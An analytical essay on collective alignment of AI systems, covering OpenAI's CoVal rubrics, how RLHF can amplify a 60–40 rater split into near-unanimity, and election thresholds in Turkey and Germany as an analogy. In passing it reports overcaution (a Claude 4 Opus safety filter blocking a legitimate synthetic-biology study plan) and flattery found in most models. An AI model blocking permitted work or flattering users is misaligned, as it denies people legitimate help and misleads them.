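Language-model classifiers then removed criteria that didn't follow the instructions ("I like this"), contradicted themselves, were unclear or had little to do with the prompt. This removes much of the noise, but it also favours people who express themselves well. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the classifiers' decisions may reflect the quirks of the models behind them. A classifier could miss the connection between the prompt and a criterion that makes sense within one religious tradition, and remove the criterion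 as irrelevant.

The full version of CoVal keeps all of the roughly 15,000 criteria that remained for 986 prompts, including those that conflict. That is about 15 per prompt, and since only six per prompt were ready-made, more than half must have come from participants. Nobody else saw a participant's own criterion, so only its author rated it. If somebody wrote that an answer should explain the religious background, the other 16 or so people who saw the prompt could not support or reject the idea. The data therefore cannot show directly whether such a criterion was one person's wish or something that half the others would have welcomed.

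### How the full version counts support

The full version gives each criterion a weight:

weight = mean rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest possible total. Because of the fourth root, each extra rater adds less weight than the one before. Sixteen raters count twice as much as one, and 81 count three times as much.

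| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a participant | One person gives +10 | +10 | 10 |
| Ready-made and widely liked | 16 people average +6 | +6 | 12 |
| Ready-made, wanted by two people | Two give +10, 14 give 0 | +1.25 | 2.5 |
| Ready-made, wanted by two and mildly disliked by the rest | Two give +10, 14 give −2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A criterion that one person adds and strongly supports counts for almost as much as one that 16 people like fairly well. It counts for four times as much as a ready-made criterion that two of 16 people want just as strongly, because the other 14 don't care and their ratings lower the mean. If those 14 mildly dislike the criterion instead, an answer that meets it loses points.

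This unintentionally helps small groups. The full version also keeps near-duplicates, so three people who separately write the same request and rate it +10 give it a combined weight of 30. But this helps cranks just as much, and it only helps people who take the trouble to write something. A group whose main concern was already among the six ready-made criteria would have done better if that concern had been left off the list.

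### From fifteen criteria to four

No single answer can satisfy 15 criteria that contradict one another, and trying to cover them all would make it very long. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a core version with up to four criteria per prompt. Using a language model and human review, they reworded every criterion in positive terms, merged overlapping ones and adjusted their ratings. They then picked the criteria with the highest average ratings that were compatible and did not repeat each other. About 95% of the prompts ended up with four criteria.

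A criterion can fail to reach the core because its average is too low, because it conflicts with a better-rated one, or because four others fill the places first. Suppose that four of 16 raters give a criterion +10 and the other 12 give it 0. Its average is +2.5, so any four compatible criteria that everybody rates +3 will take the places ahead of it. If the same four raters favour several such criteria, they can lose all of them, as group B did in the ten-principle example. Hitzig and colleagues write that the core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

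However, a criterion written by a participant has an average rating of +10 if its author gives it +10, so some of these criteria may have entered the core more easily than ready-made ones with broad but moderate support, depending on how merging changed their ratings. Merging can also keep an idea in the core. The full rubric for a prompt on universal basic income includes a criterion suggesting a payment that prevents starvation but does not cover all of a person's bills, so that people still have a reason to work. The core has no separate criterion for this, but its criterion on work incentives mentions payments at subsistence level.

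### The prompt about polygyny

One prompt in the dataset is about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having more than one wife) in rural Senegal. Its full rubric has 13 criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues point to two of them as an example of criteria that conflict. Under one, the answer should include "relevant Islamic context" to explain why people there practise and accept polygyny. Under the other, it should stick to the economic advantages and avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it.

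The core rubric has four criteria:

- a culturally sensitive, neutral tone without praise or condemnation
- factual economic advantages, with citations
- a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality
- simple analogies or metaphors to explain the economics

The core rubric leaves out both of the conflicting criteria but keeps the criterion about gender equality, which also takes the answer beyond economics. This makes the result less even-handed than it might look. An answer gains credit for discussing how polygyny affects women's equality but none for explaining what it means to the Muslims who practise it. Another place in the rubric went to a preference for simple analogies, such as comparing the family to a small business.

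The rubric does not forbid Islamic context, so an answer that includes it loses no points directly. The published example gives only plus and minus signs, so readers cannot tell whether a participant wrote the criterion or how high its rating was. It may have been dropped in favour of the conflicting criterion, or because its rating was too low. The make-up of the participant pool cannot have helped. None of the participants lived in Senegal, and Malaysia was the only one of the 19 countries with a Muslim majority. It was also one of nine countries that together supplied at most 19 participants. Muslims living elsewhere may well have taken part, but each prompt had 17 participants, so there may have been none on this one.

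A core rubric can also work against a view. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. One core criterion requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones, which contradicts the beliefs of a family with traditional religious views. Another requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the first, although core criteria are meant to be compatible. However, the grading was less strict than the wording suggests. GPT-5 Thinking received credit for all four criteria with an answer that offered the parent both an affirming script and a traditional religious one.

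### Why matching the crowd is a weak test

Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study to test whether CoVal's scores predict people's preferences. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. Each person ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a subset of 140. The researchers averaged each answer's rank to get one crowd ranking per prompt, then checked how often CoVal put a pair of answers in the same order as the crowd did.

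The full version matched the crowd on 75% of pairs and the core version on 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the core keeps most of the full version's signal for these answers. That seems right for predicting the crowd's average ranking, but the result shows very little about minorities, because averaging removes their views before the comparison.

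Suppose 20 people rank answers X, Y and Z. Seventeen put them in that order and three put them in reverse. The average positions are 1.3 for X, 2.0 for Y and 2.7 for Z, so the crowd's ranking is X, Y, Z. A rubric that contains only the majority's criteria can match this ranking on every pair and score 100%, even though it gets every one of the three dissenters' choices wrong. If the three joined the majority, neither the crowd's ranking nor the rubric's score would change. A rubric that gave the dissenters some weight could not score higher.

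Hitzig and colleagues also compared the scores with individual people's choices. People chose the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. This measure counts dissenters but pools them with everyone else, so a rubric can do well on it even if it fails one small group completely.

The choice of answers made a difference between the versions even harder to detect. For each prompt, the researchers compared the answer that the original participants had liked best with two rewrites of it, one that drew on criteria from the full version and one that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. This left out answers that a minority had preferred, such as one built around religious context. The original study had used four more varied answers per prompt, and on those the full version matched the crowd slightly better than the core did, by 61% to 58%. That gap is weak evidence that the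 core lost something, and it does not show whose preferences were involved.

A more informative test would group participants with similar rankings and measure how well each version predicts each group's choices. If the core did as well as the full version for the majority but much worse for a group of 50, that would be direct evidence of a loss. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups when a prompt divides people. They also published the full version alongside the core, so outsiders can recover what the core leaves out. Other researchers have used the data to test rules that would let small groups veto an answer.

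### What has happened since

OpenAI quickly added the results of the August study to the Model Spec. In its September 2025 release notes, it credits the collective alignment process with several improvements to the text. It does not mention the process in its notes on the next three updates, in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. Those updates dealt with topics such as mental health, emotional reliance on chatbots and the treatment of teenagers. In those notes, OpenAI does not report any move to allow the erotica that reviewers had deferred.

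In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment, and named public feedback as one of several regular reasons for changing the Spec. It does not appear to have published a second round by early December 2026. Participants in CoVal's follow-up study tested the scores and had no say over the Spec.

OpenAI has since changed the Spec considerably, reorganising it around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He regretted that it plays down loving humanity and being curious, which used to have their own sections, and disputed OpenAI's description of this as deleting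 style guidance. OpenAI can evidently give less weight to a value already in the Spec, as well as decline to add one.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also added a default about following relevant social norms. How this default affects people whose customs differ from the surrounding society's will depend largely on whose norms the model treats as relevant.

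## What guides the model on questions where no principle passed?

A chatbot has to respond, even if only by refusing, when its specification doesn't cover the subject. Suppose the public votes down a principle about explaining religious customs in believers' own terms, and a user then asks why members of a small religion avoid certain foods. The model might give the believers' reasons, a historian's reasons or none.

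On these questions, the model's response depends on the more general principles that passed, the developer's other rules, the choices of people who rated answers during training, and habits from pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the public voted only on the principles.

### How general principles and other rules fill the gap

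*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with judges. A judge starts from statutes and precedents and, if these support more than one outcome, turns to broader considerations such as justice or policy. For a model, pretraining data serves as precedent. A model usually continues "Once upon a" with "time", and in the same way it tends to answer a question about food rules with whatever kind of answer was common in its training text. For a small religion, outsiders may well have written most of that text. The comparison is imperfect because a judge gives reasons that later judges can examine, while training leaves no such record.

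General principles affect many subjects that they don't mention. In the original version of Constitutional AI, the AI judge made each comparison using one principle drawn from the list. An answer about religious food rules might therefore be judged on impartiality, which could favour a detached description over the believers' own reasons. The people who voted for impartiality may not have intended this.

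Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles settles which of two answers is better. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each of the 21 seed statements from Anthropic's experiment favoured, using pairs of answers from two public datasets of human ratings. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. When no principle favours either answer, whoever compares them can choose on any grounds.

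Buyl and colleagues point out that removing controversial principles reduces conflict but can leave more pairs of responses where no principle gives a reason to prefer one over the other. A support cutoff removes such principles, so it can make a specification look more coherent while leaving more decisions to the raters or the AI judge.

When the principles agreed with one another, human raters still went against them in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some raters may have been acting on a value missing from the list. Reward models, which learn to score answers from such ratings, departed from the principles at broadly similar rates. The chatbots the researchers then trained with those scores did not clearly learn the raters' priorities.

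Widely used models also differ where their specifications are unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. The answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini tended to prioritise emotional depth and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. Some divergence is expected because companies have different rules, but five OpenAI models covered by the same Model Spec also disagreed strongly on about 26,000 requests. The models are now old, and the requests were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users run into gaps in the specifications.

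In one request, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change because both conflicted with the family's beliefs, and an OpenAI model wrote it. The researchers asked other models whether this response complied with the Model Spec. OpenAI's o3 found that it did because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet found the curriculum inaccurate because it left out established science. When AI judges supply the training signal, the response a family like this one gets depends on how the judge applies a general rule about accuracy.

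A developer's other rules can also determine how the model responds. For example, a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Claude 4 Opus blocked a request that Zhang and colleagues considered legitimate, which was for a study plan in synthetic biology.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Most developers also train on human preferences, although they publish little about how. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained on their choices to score answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the original model. This process has no stated support cutoff, but it can suppress a minority's preferences as thoroughly as a cutoff does.

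Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The reward model assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A depends on the two scores:

chance of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

For this to equal 0.6, e^(score of A − score of B) must equal 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The gap between the scores is therefore ln(1.5), about 0.405. At this stage, the reward model still represents the split accurately.

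The next stage maximises the average score minus the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the known solution, which for two answers comes to:

new odds of A = original odds of A × e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength)

If A and B start out equally likely, the original odds are 1. With a penalty strength of 1, the new odds are 1.5 and the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With a strength of 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. With no penalty, the model would always give A, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

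The result also depends on what the original model tended to say. The table uses the same 60–40 raters throughout.

| How often the original model gave A | After training, strength 1 | After training, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Weakening the penalty preserves less of the model's pretraining habits and gives the majority of raters more influence. A minority whose answer was already rare is at a disadvantage whether the penalty is strong or weak, as the bottom row shows.

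The same arithmetic can apply to principles. Suppose an AI judge draws one of ten principles at random for each comparison, and six favour response A while four favour response B. The judge's choices split 60–40, and training on them can turn that into a 98–2 split in the model's responses. A minority's principle may therefore pass the public vote and still have almost no effect on questions where more principles favour the other response.

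Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". They derived it mathematically, then examined two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two answers to a prompt, the original model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, possibly because the answers differed in length. But two differently worded answers can express the same view, so this result does not prove that the model strongly favoured one value over another.

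The researchers also tested a different penalty, which encourages varied answers so that the model's proportions match the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B, their measure of mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Matching sometimes gives the minority its answer, but it satisfies fewer people overall. In the 60–40 example, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of people, while one that gives A 60% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Matching would also be a poor way to handle a factual question that 40% of raters got wrong.

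### What pooled comparisons leave out

With more than two answers, a reward model may not rank the majority's favourite first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree for reasons that are not in the reward model's input, the model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

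Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Y beats X 40% of the time but always beats Z, so it averages 70%. The minority's favourite gets the highest score because the majority ranks it second. Without Z, X would beat Y by 60 to 40. A minority's success can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included, much as a statement's success under a length limit depends on what else people submitted.

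Borda count also doesn't directly account for how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that mentioning the grants takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 users and gives 20 units to each of the other 20. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons favour answers that leave the grants out. Training then steers the chatbot away from information that some students need to afford college.

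The ranking matches average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant case does not meet that condition. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from pooled comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since some people feel strongly about harmful things.

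Their experiments used trained reward models and a different kind of hidden disagreement, in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety rules, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. The researchers then trained a version that estimates a range of scores for each answer. It detected the conflict without data on which criterion each rater had used, which suggests that developers could at least identify where their raters disagree.

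Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much pooling can reduce average benefit. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained model delivers. They assume that everyone's benefits run from 0 to 1, that people choose somewhat randomly but lean towards what they value more, and that data are plentiful.

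One of their proofs relies on a minority with strong preferences. Suppose people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. For 105 people out of 1,000, answer X is worth 1 and every other answer 0. For the remaining 895, X is worth 0 and every other answer 0.05. The 105 nearly always choose X, while the 895 hardly care and choose it about 44% of the time. X therefore wins half its comparisons, like every other answer, although its average value is more than twice theirs. If each person makes only one comparison, the data contain no sign of this. If people make several, a method could detect that the same people keep choosing X, but the standard method pools everyone's choices.

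An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise votes. Under the same 99% assumption, it always achieves at least 1/2.34, or about 43%, of the best possible average. RLHF has a worse guarantee. When there is a limit on how far the model may move from the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially as people choose more decisively, and under some ways of selecting the pairs the distortion has no upper bound. These are theoretical worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure the loss in any real chatbot. A good average also does not protect a minority, since Nash learning too gives A every time in the 60–40 example with no penalty.

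A linear reward model scores an answer by adding up weighted features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) cites proofs that such a model, even after optimal training, can score answer B above answer A when every rater prefers A.

### Whose preferences survive in trained models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time. They then fine-tuned seven models on feedback from different groups, using equal amounts from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained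 on Black participants'.

So the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. It is less clear that the higher-scoring models were better, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Black and conservative participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did. A scorer with a different idea of emotional awareness might have ranked the models differently.

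Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement, and found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Part of that improvement may come from the extra data, because there are 5,475 individual ratings, while majority voting leaves at most one verdict for each of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs. The result also doesn't show that dissenting raters got the answers they wanted.

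Data cleaning can remove some raters' judgments before training starts. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers often filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree. For 18.6% of prompts in the paper's experiments, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The experiments analysed ratings and did not train a new chatbot, but they suggest that a routine quality check can change which side counts as the majority.

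*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what people want when they aren't given answers to compare. It analyses 1,500 open-ended responses from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. PRISM dates from late 2023, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes, so the responses reflect experience with much older chatbots.

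Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. If each mention had counted as a vote, no value would have passed a 50% cutoff. Counting mentions this way would be unfair to the participants, since people who didn't mention a value may still support it. Gabriel's warning about "fairness" also applies to truthfulness, because the people who asked for it meant different things. Some wanted expert consensus or reliable sources, and others wanted unpopular views without "political correctness".

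People disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human. Of those who took a clear side, 131 (63%) wanted it to and 76 (37%) did not. If raters split the same way over two equally likely answers, a model trained using RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1 would give the human-like answer more than 99% of the time. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that current training overrides the preferences of people who dislike this behaviour, and cite the flattery found in most models as confirmation. However, they did not train a model, and flattery could have other causes. Their survey is better evidence that people disagree than of how training handles that disagreement.

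They also looked at 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. In two, the user picked the answer with the most factual errors. People who value truthfulness can still reward inaccurate answers if they don't spot the mistakes, so making the raters more representative would not be enough to protect even this widely shared value.

Many participants attached conditions to their wishes, such as no abusive language unless a user asks for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think that comparisons between two answers cannot capture such conditions. That claim seems too strong, because a reward model scores an answer together with the prompt and can learn to favour a different answer when the user asks for it. A model may therefore give the religious reasons behind a food rule to a believer who asks for them, even if it leaves them out by default. Someone who asks only what the rule is will probably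 get the answer that most raters preferred.

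## How many votes do election thresholds waste, and why does the number vary?

Developers have held very few public votes on AI principles, so there is little direct evidence of how much support a cutoff discards. Elections provide far more evidence, because many countries use a threshold to keep small parties out of parliament and still count the votes those parties receive. The share of votes wasted this way has ranged from 0.5% to almost half, and the height of the threshold explains only part of the difference.

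### Legal and implied thresholds

The Venice Commission (2008), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes a legal threshold as the minimum number of votes a party legally needs to share in the seats. It is usually a percentage of the national vote. *The National Electoral Threshold* (Troen, 2019), a review of 19 democracies written for Israel's parliament, found that 16 set the threshold between 3% and 5%.

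Even without a legal threshold, a party needs enough votes to win a whole seat, so the number of seats creates an implied threshold. The share of the vote that guarantees a party a seat is:

guaranteed share = 1 ÷ (number of seats + 1)

With ten seats, this is one eleventh, or 9.1%. The formula works for the D'Hondt method, a common way of sharing out seats, which divides each party's votes by one, two, three and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. To shut out a party with more than 9.1%, its rivals would need at least as many votes as that party for each of the ten seats, which would push the total, including the party's own votes, above 100%. The guaranteed share is 50% in a district with a single seat and 0.83% in Israel, which elects all 120 members in one national district.

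A party can win a seat with a smaller share of the vote if its rivals' votes are scattered. The level at which a party has a realistic chance is therefore lower, and is commonly approximated as 75% ÷ (number of seats + 1), or 6.8% for ten seats. The Venice Commission's *Report on Thresholds and Other Features of Electoral Systems Which Bar Parties* (2010) warns against applying such formulas to a whole country, because much depends on where a party's voters live. In Spain's 2004 election, the United Left won five of the 350 seats with 5% of the vote, spread across the country. The Catalan party CiU won ten seats with only 3.2%, because all its voters were in one region.

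The earlier example of 1,000 people shows how the two kinds of threshold interact. Suppose groups A, B and C are parties with 600, 300 and 100 votes, competing for ten seats. D'Hondt gives them six, three and one. C's 10% of the vote is just above the share that guarantees a seat. A legal threshold like Turkey's, which requires more than 10%, would move C's seat to A, even though A has no more votes than before.

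Wasted votes are usually measured as the share of valid votes that went to parties without seats. A country can have few wasted votes by this measure and still represent its minorities badly, partly because the measure misses partial losses. It counts the United Left's voters as fully represented, even though the party had 5% of the votes and 1.4% of the seats. The Venice Commission suggests treating a party as unrepresented if its share of seats is less than, say, a third of its share of votes, and the United Left would have counted as unrepresented by that standard. The usual measure also leaves out people who stay at home, or vote for a larger party, because their own has no chance.

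### Turkey in 2002

Turkey adopted its 10% threshold in 1983, three years after a military coup. According to *Underrepresentative Democracy* (2011), a law-review note, the armed forces blamed the turmoil of the 1970s on the parties' inability to form a stable government. No other European country had such a high threshold.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008) describes Turkey's election of November 2002. The country had gone through earthquakes in 1999 and two economic crises since, and the governing coalition was divided. Eighteen parties stood and only two passed the 10% threshold. The AKP, a conservative party, won 34.26% of the vote and 363 of the 550 seats. The CHP, on the left, won 19.4% and 178 seats. The other nine seats went to independents, who did not have to meet the threshold.

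All five parties that had won seats in 1999 fell below 10%, including the three in government. About 14.5 million votes, or 45.3% of the total, had no effect on the make-up of parliament. The AKP won 66% of the seats with about a third of the vote.

In Şırnak, a south-eastern province with three seats, DEHAP, a party with mainly Kurdish support, won 45.95% of the vote but no seats, because its national share of 6.22% was below the threshold. The AKP took two seats with 14.05%, and an independent took the third with 9.69%. Without the national threshold, DEHAP would have won at least two seats, because at most one rival could have had more than 23%, which was half of DEHAP's vote.

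Most of Turkey's wasted votes went to five parties that each won between 5% and 10% nationally. DEHAP was one of them, and the others won 9.54%, 8.36%, 7.25% and 5.13%. Together the five won 36.5% of the vote, so a 5% threshold would have cut the wasted share from 45% to about 9%. A 9% threshold would have let only one more party into parliament and still wasted about 36%. These figures assume the same votes, but people might have voted differently under another threshold.

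### Why the same threshold wastes different amounts

Turkey kept the 10% threshold for decades, but the share of wasted votes changed dramatically from one election to the next:

| Election | Votes for parties or candidates without seats |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 19.4% |
| 1991 | 0.5% |
| 1995 | 14% |
| 1999 | about 18% |
| 2002 | 45.3% |
| 2007 | 13.1% |
| 2015 | under 5% |

The figures up to 2007 come from the Court, and the last from Troen. Almost no votes were wasted in 1991 because small parties had put their candidates on larger parties' lists. Turkey had already held five elections with the 10% threshold before 2002, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the votes wasted that year. Troen wrongly presents 2002 as the first election under the rule, and the later fall in wasted votes as a sign that people had adapted to it.

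A threshold limits the votes wasted on any one party, but any number of parties can fall below it. Under a 5% threshold, a party that fails wastes less than 5% of the vote, but ten parties with 4.9% each would waste 49%.

Many votes were also wasted in two new democracies with thresholds half as high as Turkey's. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, reports that over 34% of votes in Poland's 1993 election went to parties below the 5% threshold. In Russia's 1995 election, half of the seats in the Duma went to party lists with at least 5% of the vote, and only four lists passed. The Venice Commission puts the unrepresented share at 49.5%. This figure is what remains after subtracting the votes for those four lists, so it may include spoiled ballots and votes "against all", but the ACE Project also reports that almost half of the list votes were wasted.

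In 2010, the Venice Commission described wasted votes as a problem of unsettled party systems. It put the usual waste in Germany at 3–6%, in Austria at 0.7–2% and in Sweden at 2–5.7%. Since then, Germany's 5% threshold has twice wasted far more. In 2013, parties without seats received 15.7% of the vote in the provisional result, up from 6.0% in 2009, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Press release no. 32/2013 of 23. September 2013* (2013). The liberal FDP fell from 14.6% to 4.8%, and a new party, the AfD, received 4.7%. In 2025 the wasted share was 13.7%, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). The FDP received 4.3%, and the BSW, a party founded the year before, received 4.981%.

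The next table separates parties that got at least half of the votes they needed from those that were nowhere near.

| Election | Threshold | All wasted votes | Parties at least halfway there | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 2002 | 10% | 45.3% | 36.5% (five parties) | 8.8% |
| Germany 2013 | 5% | 15.7% | 9.5% (two parties) | 6.2% |
| Germany 2025 | 5% | 13.7% | 9.3% (two parties) | 4.4% |

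In both German elections, most of the wasted votes went to two parties that narrowly missed the threshold. If the FDP and the AfD had passed it in 2013, Germany would have wasted about the same share of votes as in 2009. A threshold's height limits how large a failed party can be, but the total is hard to predict because it also depends on how many parties fall just short.

A near miss can also decide who governs. The BSW fell 9,529 votes short of the threshold in 2025, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. The conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats won 328 of the 630 seats with 45% of the vote. If the BSW had passed, by my rough calculation they would have had about 311, five short of a majority. The BSW alleged counting errors and asked for a recount. In a decision published in November 2026, the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously rejected its complaint because mere speculation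 is not enough, as Rath (2026) puts it in the headline of *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*.

Exceptions to a threshold also affect how many votes it wastes. In Germany's 2021 election, the left-wing party Die Linke won 4.9% of the vote and still got 39 seats, because at the time a party that won three constituencies could share in the seats without reaching 5%. In 2025 the BSW got no seats with a slightly larger share of the vote. Germany also exempts parties of recognised national minorities, so the SSW, which represents Danes and Frisians, has a seat with 0.2% of the vote.

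### What comparisons between countries can show

Troen's review cannot show how many more votes a country wastes, on average, for each percentage point added to its threshold. It compares the rules of 19 democracies and the changes that 20 countries have made since the late 1940s, but it examines wasted votes over time only for Israel. The share of votes wasted there rose and fell, and Troen could not establish that raising the threshold had increased it.

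A higher threshold could waste more votes or fewer. It excludes more of the parties that stand, but it also discourages small parties from standing alone and voters from choosing them. In Turkey this deterrent was strong in some years and weak in others.

Simply comparing countries would also be misleading, because they do not choose their thresholds at random. A country with many quarrelling parties has more reason to adopt a high threshold, and it would probably waste more votes than a country with three settled parties under the same rule. Troen counted 25 threshold changes, of which 20 were increases. To isolate the effect of a threshold, a researcher would need to compare similar elections before and after a change, ideally one unrelated to the state of the parties. The Turkish and German figures avoid part of this problem because the rule stayed the same, but for that reason they cannot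 show what a different threshold would have done.

### What thresholds are for

The main argument for a threshold is that, besides representing opinion, parliament has to pass laws and, in most European countries, keep a government in office. If twelve small parties hold the seats, a majority may need five of them, and any one of those five can bring the government down by leaving. The Netherlands, where 0.67% of the vote is enough for a seat, usually has ten or more parties in parliament.

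The Venice Commission also defends thresholds on democratic grounds. Voters in a parliamentary election are also choosing a government, and a small party in the middle can overturn their choice. In 1982 the German liberals switched their support from Helmut Schmidt to Helmut Kohl, which changed the chancellor between elections. A threshold reduces the number of parties that can do this.

There is good evidence that thresholds can create majorities that proportional results would not. If Turkey had divided its seats in 2002 in proportion to votes among all parties above 5%, the AKP would have won about 38% of them and needed partners. With the 10% threshold, it governed alone until the next election in 2007. In Germany in 2025, two parties could form a government because the FDP and the BSW had missed the threshold, as the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats,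 pointed out.

The evidence that thresholds make government more stable over the long run is much weaker. Turkey's government told the European Court that the country had changed governments 20 times in the 19 years before the coup, when it had no national threshold. *Underrepresentative Democracy* counts how many elections led to single-party governments rather than coalitions. Two of four elections did so before the coup, and five of eight did from 1983 to 2011. That is a small change, and either the coup or the new constitution that followed could also have affected how long governments lasted.

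Troen notes that having fewer parties can even make coalitions harder to build, because a large party has fewer possible partners. A country may also be able to keep its threshold and waste fewer votes. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (Peters, 2026) discusses letting voters name a replacement party in case their first choice misses the threshold. The BSW's 2.5 million voters would then have had some influence on the result, although the party would still have had no seats.

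### How two courts weighed the loss

Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak, who had stood for DEHAP in Şırnak, argued that the 10% threshold violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires elections to ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people". In July 2008 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by 13 votes to four.

The majority accepted that preventing a fragmented parliament was a legitimate aim and that no electoral system can avoid wasted votes altogether. It was less comfortable with the figure. It noted that thresholds of about 5% were closer to common European practice and said that "in general a 10% electoral threshold appears excessive". But it gave three reasons for not finding a violation:

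- The 2002 election took place in a crisis, and in no other election under the rule had wasted votes exceeded 19.4%.
- Small parties could get round the threshold by running their candidates as independents or on another party's list.
- Turkey's own Constitutional Court kept watch on the system, and in 1995 it had struck down an additional 25% threshold within provinces.

The four dissenting judges complained that the majority had accepted the stability argument without examining it, though they did not object to thresholds as such. They also thought the crisis of 2002 was irrelevant, since Turkey had used the same rule before and after it. Their best argument concerned the ways round the threshold, which the majority called "stratagems". These depended on political deals, could disappear at any time, and let small parties into parliament, which the threshold was supposed to prevent. The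 dissenters reasoned that if the rule was acceptable only because parties could evade it, the majority had partly conceded that it was unacceptable.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a stricter test in July 2024. A reform the year before had removed the exception for parties that win three constituencies, so nearly every party needed 5% of the vote to enter parliament. In *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), the court starts from the principle that all votes should count equally. A threshold breaks this principle, so it has to be both suitable and necessary for keeping parliament working.

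The judges found the 5% threshold suitable but, by seven votes to one, "not fully necessary" in its new form. Their concern was the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria and had won 5.2% of the national vote in 2021. If it fell below 5%, the law would exclude it. But its members always sit in a joint parliamentary group with the CDU, so excluding them would do nothing to prevent parliament from fragmenting into more groups. The court put the three-constituency exception back in force until parliament passes a new law.

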